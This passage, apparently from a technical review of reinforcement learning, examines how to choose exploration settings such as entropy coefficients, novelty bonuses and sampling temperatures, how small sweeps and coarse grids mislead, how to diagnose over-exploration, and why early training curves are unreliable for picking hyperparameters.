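The runaway entropy has a simple mathematical explanation. With a fixed number of possible moves, entropy has a maximum. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an entropy of

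$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

which has no maximum. Every doubling of $\sigma$ adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for each dimension of the action. For a robot with six motors and a coefficient of 0.05, each doubling adds about 0.21 to the objective. If the simulator cuts off actions at a fixed limit, very wide noise soon pushes almost every action to one limit or the other. Widening it further barely changes the robot's behaviour or its reward, but the entropy term continues to pay for it.

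The values in this sweep are too widely spaced to locate the best coefficient. None fall between 0 and 0.01 or between 0.01 and 0.05, the region where the effect changes from helpful to mostly harmful. Three of the six values are 0.5 or more, where the agents were already doing badly. The sweep is much better evidence that PPO needs a small coefficient in these tasks than that each task needs a different one.

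### How far ahead an exploration signal looks

Exploration parameters can also control what counts as novel, not only how much novelty is rewarded. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained agents without any reward from the environment. Their method, C-TeC, learns which later states are likely to follow from the current state and action, then rewards the agent for actions whose later states are hard to predict.

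A discount factor sets how far into the future the method looks. It samples a state $\Delta$ steps ahead with probability

$$P(\Delta) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^{\Delta}$$

which gives an average of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A discount factor of 0.99 means looking 99 steps ahead on average, while 0.91 means about 10. This is separate from the discount factor that the agent uses for its return.

Mohamed and colleagues varied the discount factor in three simulated robot environments. They measured coverage as the number of different positions the agent visited or, for a robot arm, the number of different positions it moved a cube into. Smaller discount factors worked better for a humanoid in a U-shaped maze. The arm, whose task was to move the cube between bins, explored best at 0.99. A four-legged robot in a large maze explored faster at 0.91, but the different values gave similar coverage by the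 end of training.

For the four-legged robot, the best value therefore depends on when training stops. At C-TeC's standard settings, the robot had visited about 1,900 positions after 50 million steps and 2,500 after 500 million. The arm had produced about 40,000 cube positions after 50 million steps and 135,000 after 500 million. Stopping every run at 50 million steps would mean comparing agents at very different stages of exploration, and the best value found in the maze might no longer matter in a longer run.

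The sweep measured coverage, not return, so it doesn't show how much reward an agent would lose at the wrong discount factor. An agent that visits more positions doesn't necessarily get better at a particular task. For Craftax, a survival game, Mohamed and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.3, with which the agent looks less than half a step ahead on average. They also used a different learning algorithm and similarity measure, so this isn't a controlled comparison with the robots.

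The choice also made little difference to their main conclusion about which method explored most. In a related test, they either sampled future states uniformly or raised the discount factor during training to 0.99, starting from either 0.1 or 0.9. Every version explored more than the competing methods in all three robot environments.

### Single values that worked across environments

Some sweeps suggest that one setting can suit several environments. C-TeC has another parameter, a temperature in the loss function that trains its representations, which controls how strongly the method pulls matching states together compared with spreading all states apart. Mohamed and colleagues normally let the agent learn this value, but they also tested fixed ones. The value markedly affected coverage, but 1 generally worked well across the environments.

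A parameter can therefore matter a lot without needing a separate value for each environment. Suppose two environments both score 90 at a value of 1 and 20 at a value of 0.1. Choosing 0.1 loses 70 points in each, but 1 is the best setting in both, so hyperparameter sensitivity as Adkins and colleagues define it is zero. Even a steep plot for one environment can't show whether other environments need a different value.

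Rahman and Xue propose a method that adds a random number between $-a$ and $a$ to the average action when updating the policy, which keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. They tested values of $a$ from 0.001 to 1,000. Very small values made the method behave like ordinary PPO and very large ones made the policy close to random, but values from 0.1 to 3 often worked well. They used 0.5 in all 18 of their environments.

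With this one value, Rahman and Xue's method had a higher average return than PPO in all 11 DeepMind Control tasks for which they tabulate results. After 8 million steps, its average return was 292, compared with 124 for PPO, in a running task for a two-legged walker, and 40, compared with 24, in a task where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. The value may not have been the best for every task, and they chose it after seeing results from some of the same environments.

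DISCOVER, an exploration method from 2022, also worked adequately with one parameter value on all its test tasks. This is useful for experimenters who want to avoid a compute-heavy search, but they would need to run that search to learn how much an agent could gain from a separate value for each task.

In NFQ2.0, a 2025 study of the CartPole task, epsilon had little effect. The agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and random actions might add little because an untrained agent soon lets the pole fall. It therefore sees many angles and speeds without trying to explore, and it quickly finds out that it has made a mistake. An experimenter who tested only CartPole could easily conclude that epsilon hardly matters. It might matter much more in Deepsea, where the same agent would need a long run of correct moves before it saw any useful reward.

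### Language models

The best amount of exploration when training a language model by reinforcement learning can depend on the starting model as well as on the problems. Liu, Yang and colleagues studied this in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) while training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths and programming. They first trained it on worked answers from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning with automatic checks of its own answers.

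Their exploration parameter is the sampling temperature, $T$. The model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and picks token $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. It changes how the model picks tokens, while the entropy coefficient, which some papers also call a temperature, changes the objective the model learns from.

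Both too little and too much variety are a problem because of how the model learns. For each question, the model writes a group of 8 or 16 responses. The training program scores each response, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the responses are correct or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

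If each response has an independent chance $p$ of being correct, a group of $G$ contains both correct and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each response is independently correct with probability $p$, a group of eight has a 99% chance of containing both right and wrong responses when $p$ is 0.5, but only a 34% chance when $p$ is 0.05. At a very low temperature, the responses are nearly identical, so they tend to be right or wrong together even on a question of medium difficulty. At a very high temperature, stray tokens spoil the reasoning and $p$ falls towards zero. The useful range in between depends on how hard the questions are for the model.

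Liu and colleagues therefore recommend setting a target entropy instead of a fixed temperature. As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing $T$ so that the entropy of the model's token choices, measured after the temperature adjustment, stays around 0.3. They report that this usually balances exploration and exploitation well.

When a model chooses between two tokens, an entropy of 0.3 (using natural logarithms) corresponds to probabilities of about 91% and 9%. A model that gives the tokens 95% and 5% at a temperature of 1 needs a temperature of about 1.27 to reach this target, while a model that gives them 85% and 15% needs about 0.75. One shared temperature would give the two models different amounts of randomness. A real model's entropy is an average over many tokens, most of which have more than two alternatives.

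The rule still contains a number that someone has to choose. Liu and colleagues developed the rule with models that all descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their evidence can't establish that 0.3 suits other model families or other kinds of problem. The April 2026 paper on UEC-RL, a method for language models, states that no setting is universal. In an August 2026 study of variational parameter exploration, the default amount of noise suited one model but not another.

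The August paper also warns against using entropy as a measure of exploration. A model with lower entropy than another could still try more ideas. For example, a model that is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore" has an entropy of 0.69 at that token, although both words may lead to the same solution. A model with a 5% chance of starting a completely different proof has an entropy of only 0.20 at the token where the proofs diverge. If the rest of a 1,000-token answer is predictable, that token adds just 0.0002 to the average entropy per token.

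### How few seeds and coarse grids can mislead

A sweep can produce a different best value in each environment even when the parameter has no effect at all. Suppose an experimenter tries five values in six environments, and all five are equally good everywhere. Random differences between runs then decide the winner. The chance that all six environments have the same winner is $1/5^5$, or 1 in 3,125. The expected number of different winners is

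$$5\left(1 - 0.8^6\right) \approx 3.7$$

In Dong and colleagues' table, four of the five candidate values were chosen for at least one of the six tasks. Choosing values at random would produce about the same spread, so the spread isn't evidence that the tasks differ. Evidence of a difference has to come from the gaps between the training curves.

The same check applies to the table of bonus scales for VBE and its competitors. In River Swim, four of the five methods did best at a scale of 10. If the three candidate scales were equally good and the methods' results were independent, at least four of the five methods would have the same best scale about 14% of the time. In Mountain Car, all five methods had a best scale of 1, but only three of them learned the task, and three methods would have the same best scale by chance one time in nine.

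Choosing the value with the highest score also exaggerates the benefit of separate tuning. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the experimenter uses five seeds for each value. The average for each value then has a standard error of 8.9 points, and the best of five equally good values will look about 10.4 points better than it is. If the experimenter instead chooses a single value for six environments, its score is averaged over all six and is less noisy, so it is only about 4.2 points too high. The experimenter would report a hyperparameter sensitivity of about 6 points when the true figure is zero. With 30 seeds, the false figure falls to about 2.5 points. Testing the chosen values again with fresh seeds removes the bias, though the new scores will still be somewhat noisy.

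Even when one value really is better, a small sweep often picks the wrong one. If two values' average scores differ by 5 points and runs vary as before, the experimenter picks the worse value about 35% of the time with five seeds, 17% with 30 and 4% with 100. The mistake loses only 5 points, but it can make two similar environments appear to need quite different settings.

A coarse grid can exaggerate or hide differences between environments, and running more seeds doesn't fix this. Suppose the best entropy coefficient is 0.030 in one environment and 0.033 in another, and that performance falls off evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the sweep tries only 0.02 and 0.05, it will pick 0.02 in the first environment and 0.05 in the second, because the midpoint between them on that scale is about 0.032. The selected values then differ by a factor of 2.5, although the best values differ by only 10%.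 A sweep can also hide a large difference. If the best bonus scales are 0.1 and 0.9, a sweep of 1, 3 and 10 is likely to pick 1 for both.

Trends across a whole sweep are more reliable than which setting scored best. In River Swim, for example, Wahab and colleagues tested each bonus scale with four ensemble sizes and 30 runs per size. Comparing the smallest scale with the largest can therefore use 120 runs on each side, while comparing two individual combinations of scale and ensemble size uses 30 on each side. If the runs are equally variable, the larger comparison has half the standard error. The opposite trends in River Swim and Puddle World are therefore better evidence that environments need different amounts of exploration than the best values in the table are.

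## What goes wrong when an agent explores too much

An agent explores too much when it would have reached a higher return within its training budget by exploring less. In Puddle World and Mountain Car, a larger bonus made the VBE agent perform worse, but the reason isn't clear from the scores alone. The agent may have spent its steps in places where it learned nothing useful, or it may have learned to collect bonuses instead of task reward. An entropy term can also make an agent undervalue precise actions. Sometimes the agent has learned a good policy, but random exploratory moves lower its score.

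### Training spent on states that teach nothing

An exploration bonus is meant to lead the agent to useful information, but it rewards a proxy such as rarity or surprise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play mode keeps the display on, but its digits and colours are generated randomly by a known rule, so watching it teaches the agent nothing about the alarm.

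If the agent gets a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th time it sees the same observation, it collects about 200 in bonuses over 10,000 steps in inspection mode, where it sees almost nothing but zeros. In play mode, pressing buttons at random produces four different observations and earns about 360 over the same number of steps. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection. A bonus for surprising observations also leads the agent to skip inspection.

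More training can't fix this, because an agent that picks the display is correctly maximising its bonus. But the example has no task reward, and its designers built it to expose the failure, so it doesn't show how often ordinary environments contain such a distraction.

Noise causes a similar problem. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some bonuses don't distinguish between what the agent has yet to learn and what is random. In a noisy environment these bonuses may never fade, so the agent keeps going back to states it already understands.

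A bonus also stops being useful if nearly every state looks new. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), exploration bonuses lowered the score on the Atari game Q\*bert. The game changed too abruptly for the model behind the bonus to predict, so almost every state earned nearly the same bonus. That gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another, although it does reward prolonging the episode.

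Some agents already explore enough without a bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares two versions of a language-model agent that answers questions by retrieving paragraphs. Both earned 1 for a correct answer, and one also earned 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The version with the bonus solved four problems that the starting model couldn't, but failed on three that the starting model could solve. The version without the bonus made a larger net gain. The starting model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, which left little for a novelty bonus to add. With so few problems, this is only weak evidence that the bonus did harm.

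### A bonus that outweighs the goal

In *HYPER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) put an agent in a room of 30 by 30 squares with two goals. A decoy near the starting point gives a reward of 0.1, the real goal in a corner gives 1, and reaching either ends the episode. The agent uses Q-learning and gets a bonus that shrinks as it repeats a move.

Wang and colleagues trained the agent for a million steps at each of ten values of the bonus coefficient, $\beta$. Their maps of where it went show that it settled for the decoy at $\beta = 0.01$ and learned a nearly optimal policy at 0.1. At 1, it found the real goal but kept visiting every part of the room about equally often and never learned to return to the goal consistently.

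The bonus does fade, but this can take millions of steps. For a rough estimate, the room has 900 squares with four moves from each, or 3,600 combinations. Suppose the agent tries them all equally often, the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries of each, and ending the episode at the goal means giving up 100 more steps of wandering. Those steps would earn $100\beta/\sqrt{n}$ in bonuses, so the goal's reward of 1 is larger only once $n$ exceeds $(100\beta)^2$. That takes 360,000 steps at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 times as many, or 36 million, at $\beta = 1$.

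Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other rewards and list the values of $\beta$ that worked:

| Reward at the real goal | Reward at the decoy | Workable values of $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005, 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.5, 1 |

No single value works in all four rooms. The third room is the first with both rewards multiplied by ten, so the scaling rule for bonuses predicts that values of 0.05 and 0.1 will work there, which is fairly close to the values that did work.

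The exact limits are uncertain because the paper gives three different accounts of the first room. According to the text, values from 0.005 to just under 0.5 worked, but the table stops at 0.01, and the map for 0.01 shows the agent stuck at the decoy. A value of 1 is too high in all three accounts.

Hyper, a proposed remedy for excessive exploration, starts each episode with a policy that learns from task reward alone, then switches to an exploring policy partway through. Both policies learn from all the data, but the experimenter finally uses only the first, whose training involves no trade-off between task reward and an exploration bonus.

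The conflict between exploring and earning reward is especially direct when the agent has to stay in one place. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, built a corridor in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. A count bonus for the goal square shrinks with every step the agent stays, while any unexplored squares further on would offer a larger bonus.

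The experiments used bonus coefficients from 0.01 to 100. In the corridor, agents learned very little at either end of that range. In Deepsea, the grid where the agent has to move right at every step, exploring and earning reward lead in the same direction. Two agents with a separate policy for task reward did well there at almost every coefficient.

### Atari games that didn't need the bonus

In the late 2010s, researchers often tuned exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and then used the same settings in other games. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested how well this worked in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They trained the same Rainbow agent for 200 million frames with each of several bonuses added to its epsilon-greedy exploration, and compared it with epsilon-greedy exploration alone.

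On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy did badly, while a pseudo-count bonus, which estimates how often the agent has seen similar screens, reached about 5,000 points. Taïga and colleagues also tested five other games, four of them easy to explore. The pseudo-count bonus did worse than epsilon-greedy on all five except Seaquest. Random network distillation and the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues only matched epsilon-greedy.

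*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), a fuller version of the study, covers 60 games. Bonuses raised scores in a few of them and lowered scores by about as much in others. Even in six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy overall, and on Gravitar they did clearly worse.

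Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge could have favoured settings that explore too much for other games. To check, Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. Scores rose in those games, and on Seaquest, for example, the pseudo-count agent's improvement over epsilon-greedy went from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus did better on easy games outside the five.

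This makes the choice of tuning game a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't test separate tuning, because the new search still chose one setting for all 60 games. If each game could have its own coefficient, the experimenter could set it to zero wherever the bonus did harm, which would leave the epsilon-greedy agent. Separate tuning would therefore remove most of the losses almost by definition, but the experimenter would still need the compute to run the search.

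### An entropy term that makes precise control look bad

An entropy term can change which action looks best even after unlimited training. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then chooses a second number. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other number loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1.

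The right choice is obviously the good state, followed by a number near zero. But with an entropy coefficient of $\alpha$, the value of a state also includes the entropy that the agent can collect there:

$$V(s) = \alpha \ln \int e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\,da$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$. The good state has a range of safe actions only 0.2 wide, while in the bad state the whole range of 2 is equally good. At $\alpha = 1$, this gives

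$$V_{\text{good}} \approx \ln(0.2\,e^{1}) \approx -0.61, \qquad V_{\text{bad}} = \ln(2\,e^{-1}) \approx -0.31$$

The agent therefore heads for the bad state. The good state's reward is higher by 2, but the bad state's range of actions is ten times as wide, which adds $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, in entropy. The agent chooses correctly only if the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ is below $2/\ln 10$, or about 0.87. That limit depends on the rewards, and Zhang and colleagues show that for any positive $\alpha$, some penalty in the bad state produces the same mistake.

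They then compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy method, with PPO on six control tasks, using five seeds for each. SAC had a fixed entropy coefficient of 0.2, and PPO had no entropy term. SAC did worse than PPO on three tasks that require precise control: steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor and walking with a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping on one leg. PPO got stuck in front of the wall, where more exploration would probably have helped.

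A version of SAC that adjusts its own entropy coefficient did better than the fixed version in some of the tasks that require precision, but it didn't outperform PPO. The adjusted coefficient is the same in every state, so this version can't reduce randomness only where precision is needed.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison can't establish the cause. DDPG would be a closer match for SAC. It also reuses old experience, but it has no entropy term and explores by adding noise to its actions. Zhang and colleagues ran DDPG on all six tasks but report its results only as curves.

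Their better evidence comes from a second value network, trained alongside SAC's own on the same data but without the entropy term. At one point, when the vehicle was about to leave the track, SAC's network gave a higher value to an action that took it further off course, while the second network gave a higher value to steering back. Missing data can't explain the difference, since both networks had learned from the same data. Zhang and colleagues then made the agent rely on the second network wherever the two networks' values differed greatly, and its performance improved in both the vehicle and quadrotor tasks.

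Tasks that look similar can also need different amounts of precision. SAC quickly learned to fly a simplified quadrotor that needed only thrust and pitch control, but always failed when it had to control four rotors with realistic dynamics.

### Scores that include exploratory moves

An agent that has learned well can also look bad if the experimenter records its return while it is still making random moves. Testing it with exploration switched off removes this problem. Exploration lowers the measured return most where the agent can't recover from a mistake, as on the narrow path. In *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), turning off the policy's noise often made little difference in simpler tasks such as swinging up a pole, but it made a clear difference for a simulated humanoid, because a fall ended the episode.

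A test without noise can't undo the effects of training with it. An agent that learns to walk with shaky steps has good reason to keep well away from a ledge, and when the shaking stops it will still take the long way round. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) includes a proof that this loss can be substantial. In an environment constructed for the proof, using the policy that was best under noise loses at least

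$$0.28\,L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

once the noise is off, compared with the best noise-free policy. Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of dimensions in an action, and $L$ limits how steeply the reward can change. Doubling the noise doubles this minimum loss.

*Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses simulated tasks and separates the returns that agents collected during noisy training from their returns in later tests. Across environments, agents with more noise visited more states but had lower test returns.

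Returns during training on Mountain Car were an exception and rose with the noise, because visiting more states directly helps the car reach its goal. VBE's stronger bonuses could still do harm there if random noise explores too little and a modest bonus already explores enough.

Noise during testing can even raise the score. In *Evolutionary Stochastic Policy Distillation* (2020), a suitable amount of noise made a simulated robot arm succeed more often at pushing, sliding and picking up objects. The learned policies had small systematic errors, and a little randomness helped the arm overcome them.

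### Too little and too much in the same environment

Lowering the exploration parameter to be safe can do as much harm as setting it too high. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, encountered both errors in MysteryPath, where an agent has 128 steps to follow an invisible path to a goal. A wrong step sends it back to the start. Every episode has a new path, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember which squares were safe. They tested five types of network with memory and one without, with ten seeds each.

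In one version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1/128 for every wrong step. Without an exploration bonus, no agent reached the goal in 20 million steps. The agents learned to avoid wrong steps by staying on known safe squares until time ran out. Malegaonkar and colleagues then added E3B, a bonus for observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, with a coefficient of 0.03. With the bonus, agents reached the goal within the first few thousand steps, and the two best types of network eventually succeeded in 55% and 58% of episodes.

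Staying safe was a poor policy even allowing for the penalty. In one set of runs, agents with the bonus made about seven wrong steps per episode, for a total penalty of 0.055, and reached the goal 63% of the time, so their average return was about 0.58. The agents that stayed safe got 0. But taking seven wrong steps per episode is better than staying safe only if the agent reaches the goal in more than about 5% of episodes, and an agent that has never seen the goal has no evidence that it ever will.

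Malegaonkar and colleagues also raised the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.1 for the two most responsive types of network, in a version without the penalty. After 5 million steps, both had a success rate of zero, compared with about 22% and 23% at 0.03. The researchers ran only one seed of each at 0.1, but zero is at least three standard deviations below the average at 0.03, so an unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation. The agents might have recovered in a longer run.

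Even at 0.03, whether the bonus helped depended on what else the environment rewarded. These are average success rates for the five types of network with memory:

| What the environment rewards | No bonus | E3B at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 16% | 38% |
| Reaching the goal, with a penalty for wrong steps | 0% | 36% |
| Reaching the goal, plus a little for re-entering known squares | 4% | 37% |
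| Making progress along the path | 49% | 39% |

With the bonus, the success rate was between 36% and 39% whatever the environment rewarded, which suggests that the agents were learning mainly from the bonus. The bonus raised the success rate a lot when the environment's own reward gave the agents little guidance or discouraged them from trying, but lowered it in the version where that reward already led them along the path. In that version, NovelD, a much smaller bonus per step, did no harm on average, and the success rate was 51%.

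Exploring did not help the network without memory. When only the goal earned a reward, E3B reduced its success rate from 6% to almost zero, because the network had no record of which squares it had tried.

### Telling the two errors apart in training logs

Too much and too little exploration can both produce a low, flat training curve. A few other measurements help to distinguish them:

| Measurement | Too little exploration | Too much exploration |
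|---|---|---|
| First time the agent reaches the goal | Very late or never | Often early |
| Later visits to the goal | Frequent, if it finds the goal at all | Irregular |
| States visited late in training | The same few | Many, about equally often |
| Return with exploration switched off | Still low | Sometimes much higher |

The clearest sign that an agent explores too much is that it finds the goal but doesn't learn to return to it. In Wang and colleagues' hardest mazes, a curiosity-driven agent with $\beta = 1$ found the goal but never learned to reach it reliably. An agent that explored only with random noise hardly ever found the goal, but quickly learned to return to it when it did.

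An agent that keeps moving after it reaches the goal may have explored too little, although an excessive exploration bonus can produce the same behavior. In Schäfer and colleagues' corridor, many agents reached the goal and then moved back and forth between it and the next square. In a 20-step episode with the goal ten squares away, that earns 0.85, while staying at the goal earns 1.8. The researchers suspect that the agents rarely discovered the reward for staying, because each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.01.

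High entropy late in training doesn't prove over-exploration, because varied actions may all lead to the same few states. The agents that stayed on safe squares in MysteryPath had high entropy throughout. Entropy is therefore much more informative alongside a count of the different states the agent visits.

If an agent does well with exploration switched off and badly with it on, it has learned the task, and the experimenter may only need to reduce exploration at the end of training. If it does badly in both cases, the data it collected may still be useful for training another policy. In one of Schäfer and colleagues' Deepsea experiments, a policy that learned only from exploration bonuses never earned high returns, but a second policy learned to solve the task from the data the first policy had collected.

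When the logs are ambiguous, the experimenter can copy several partly trained agents and continue training the copies with a lower exploration parameter. If the copies outperform the originals in tests without exploratory moves, the originals were exploring too much.

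## Choosing a value from training curves

A parameter search uses most of its compute on full-length runs of settings that the experimenter then discards. If the early part of a training curve predicted the final return, the experimenter could stop bad runs early. Many curves start flat, rise steeply and then level off, so one possible shortcut is to judge each setting by its inflection point, where the curve is steepest. But stronger exploration can delay the rise and still lead to a higher return, in which case an experimenter who favors early inflection points will pick the wrong value.

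### Inflection in time and inflection in the parameter

An inflection point is where a curve's second derivative changes sign. On a plot of return against training steps, each setting has its own curve, and the inflection point is a point in training. On a plot of final score against the parameter's value, the whole sweep forms one curve, and the inflection point is a parameter value, such as a bonus coefficient of 0.03.

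That value is usually a bad choice. Suppose the final score peaks at some bonus coefficient and falls off on both sides in a bell shape:

$$S(x) = S_{\max}\, e^{-x^2/(2w^2)}$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the best coefficient on a logarithmic scale, and $w$ sets the width of the bell. The inflection points are at $x = \pm w$, where the score is $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%, of its maximum. An experimenter who chose an inflection point instead of the peak would lose 39% of the maximum score. Anyone who has the final scores can find the peak directly from them.

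Inflection points in training time are more useful, because they appear before the final scores do.

### A worked example

The logistic function is a simple model of a training curve:

$$R(t) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

The return starts near $R_0$ and levels off at $A$, and $k$ sets how steep the rise is. The inflection point is at $t = m$, where the agent has made half of its total gain and the slope reaches its maximum of $k(A-R_0)/4$.

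Suppose a hypothetical environment has $R_0 = 0$ and $k = 2$ per million steps. With weak exploration, the training curve has a plateau of $A = 60$ and an inflection point at 2 million steps. With strong exploration, the plateau is $A = 90$, but the curve doesn't reach its inflection point until 5 million steps.

| Training steps | Return with weak exploration | Return with strong exploration |
|---|---|---|
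| 2 million | 30 | 0.2 |
| 3 million | 53 | 2 |
| 4 million | 59 | 11 |
| 5 million | 60 | 45 |
| 6 million | 60 | 79 |
| 8 million | 60 | 90 |

At 3 million steps, weak exploration scores 53 and strong exploration scores 2, so an experimenter who stopped there would choose weak exploration. The curves cross at about 5.3 million steps, and by 8 million strong exploration is 30 points ahead.

The best setting is the one whose curve is highest when training ends. The earliest inflection point is a poor guide because it would also pick weak exploration, and a late one is no better as a rule, since a setting can be both slow and bad. Which setting ends highest depends on the training budget, and with only 5 million steps, weak exploration is the right choice.

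The slopes of the curves can warn of a change in the lead earlier than the scores do. At 3 million steps, the weak-exploration curve is still rising faster, at about 13 points per million steps, compared with 3 for the strong-exploration curve. From about 3.4 million steps, the strong-exploration curve rises faster, almost 2 million steps before it takes the lead.

Strong exploration overtakes weak exploration much later when measured by average return over the whole of training, at about 11 million steps. With a budget of 8 million steps, the average is 45 for weak exploration and 34 for strong, although the final returns are 60 and 90. Weak exploration is therefore still the better setting at that budget for an agent that learns while deployed.

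Early readings can work well in environments that are easy to explore, where no setting's curve will rise late in training. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated plant-watering robot that can't always observe its rewards. They lowered epsilon from 1 to 0.1 at four rates, the fastest 50 times the slowest, and compared the training curves in two versions of the environment with ten seeds each. Slower decay led to more exploratory moves, which reduced the area under the curve and brought no significant benefit.

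### Fitting the curve to real runs

To fit a logistic curve, the experimenter tests the agent at regular intervals with exploration turned off and smooths the results. A moving average centred on each point is safer than one over the most recent steps, because an average over the last million steps makes the rise appear about half a million steps late. The experimenter can then try a grid of values for $A$ and $m$, find the best $R_0$ and $k$ for each pair, and keep the combination with the smallest squared error. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the seeds gives a rough estimate of each parameter's uncertainty.

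The plateau is very hard to estimate before the inflection point. When $t$ is well below $m$ and $R_0 = 0$, the formula is approximately

$$R(t) \approx \left(A\,e^{-km}\right) e^{kt}$$

The data determine $k$ and the product in brackets, but they can't separate $A$ from $m$. A low plateau that arrives soon looks the same as a high plateau that arrives late. These three curves all have $k = 2$ per million steps:

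| Plateau | Inflection point | Return at 3 million steps | Return at 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.45 million | 1.56 | 22.5 |
| 90 | 5 million | 1.62 | 45 |
| 900 | 6.15 million | 1.65 | 82 |

At 3 million steps the returns differ by less than 0.1, a gap that noise would hide in any real experiment. By 5 million steps they are easy to tell apart. The inflection point is therefore useful mainly as a sign that a curve has gone far enough to predict its plateau.

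Averaging the runs before fitting can also mislead. Suppose that every run with weak exploration jumps from 0 to 60 in a single step, and that the timing of the jump follows a logistic distribution centred on 2 million steps with a standard deviation of about 0.9 million. The average of many such runs is the smooth weak-exploration curve in the example, though no individual run follows that curve. The average score of 53 at 3 million steps then means that 88% of the runs have learned the task and 12% have learned nothing. It is better to fit each run separately and report how many have learned the task.

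Some training curves don't fit a single logistic curve. A game with several rooms can produce a separate rise for each room, so a plateau at 60 may be temporary. Returns can also fall. In one version of the plant-watering environment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling's agent got worse after 6 million steps, which they attribute to the network losing its ability to adapt.

### How early scores misled on Atari

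The most direct evidence on early readings of exploration parameters comes from Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*. They trained agents similar to Rainbow on 15 Atari games for 200 million frames, with at least five seeds per setting, and changed one exploration control at a time:

- epsilon
- the temperature, which controls how often the agent picks actions with lower ratings
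- the probability of repeating the previous action
- optimism, which makes the agent give more weight to the better outcomes it predicts for an action

The final score was the average return over the last 10% of training, measured without exploratory moves. For each of the four controls, the best value differed between games, and choosing it separately for each game gave a higher average rank than any single value. Ranks weight all games equally, but they don't show how many points a shared value loses.

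Schaul and colleagues tested early selection by choosing the value with the highest average return in the first 10% of training, or 20 million frames, and checking its final score. They rescaled the final scores in each game so that the worst value got 0 and the best got 1. The value chosen early often scored well below 1. Early selection worked well in some games and better for some controls than for others, but they conclude that it isn't reliable overall.

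This scale exaggerates the loss in games where the parameter hardly matters. Even if all the candidate values were equally good, the value that looked best early in training would score only about 0.5 on average. Losing half the range is trivial when the range is 3 points, but may not be when it is 3,000. The result is therefore good evidence that early and final rankings disagree, but weaker evidence of how much this matters in each game.

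Schaul and colleagues propose choosing repeatedly throughout training. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm picks one of the candidate settings, favouring those whose recent episodes have often exceeded the recent average return. All the episodes train the same network. Ideally the algorithm would favour the settings that produce the most learning progress, which they define as the local steepness of the training curve. An agent can't measure that during training without a lot of extra computation, so they used each episode's return as a substitute.

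On the full set of 57 Atari games, the bandit chose among 60 combinations of epsilon, repeat probability and optimism. Its median score was 113% of human performance, compared with 118% for a fixed, well-tuned setting with epsilon at 0.01, and the margins of error (2 and 6 percentage points) overlap. The bandit generally started with high values of epsilon and moved to lower ones, at a different pace in each game. Performance dropped substantially when the bandit could also bias the agent towards particular actions.

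They also tried two standard bandit algorithms, which assume that each option's average payoff never changes. These sometimes did much worse than picking settings at random, apparently because they settled on settings that were good only early in training. This is the same mistake as stopping at 3 million steps in the worked example, except that it happens within a single training run.

### Good settings move during training

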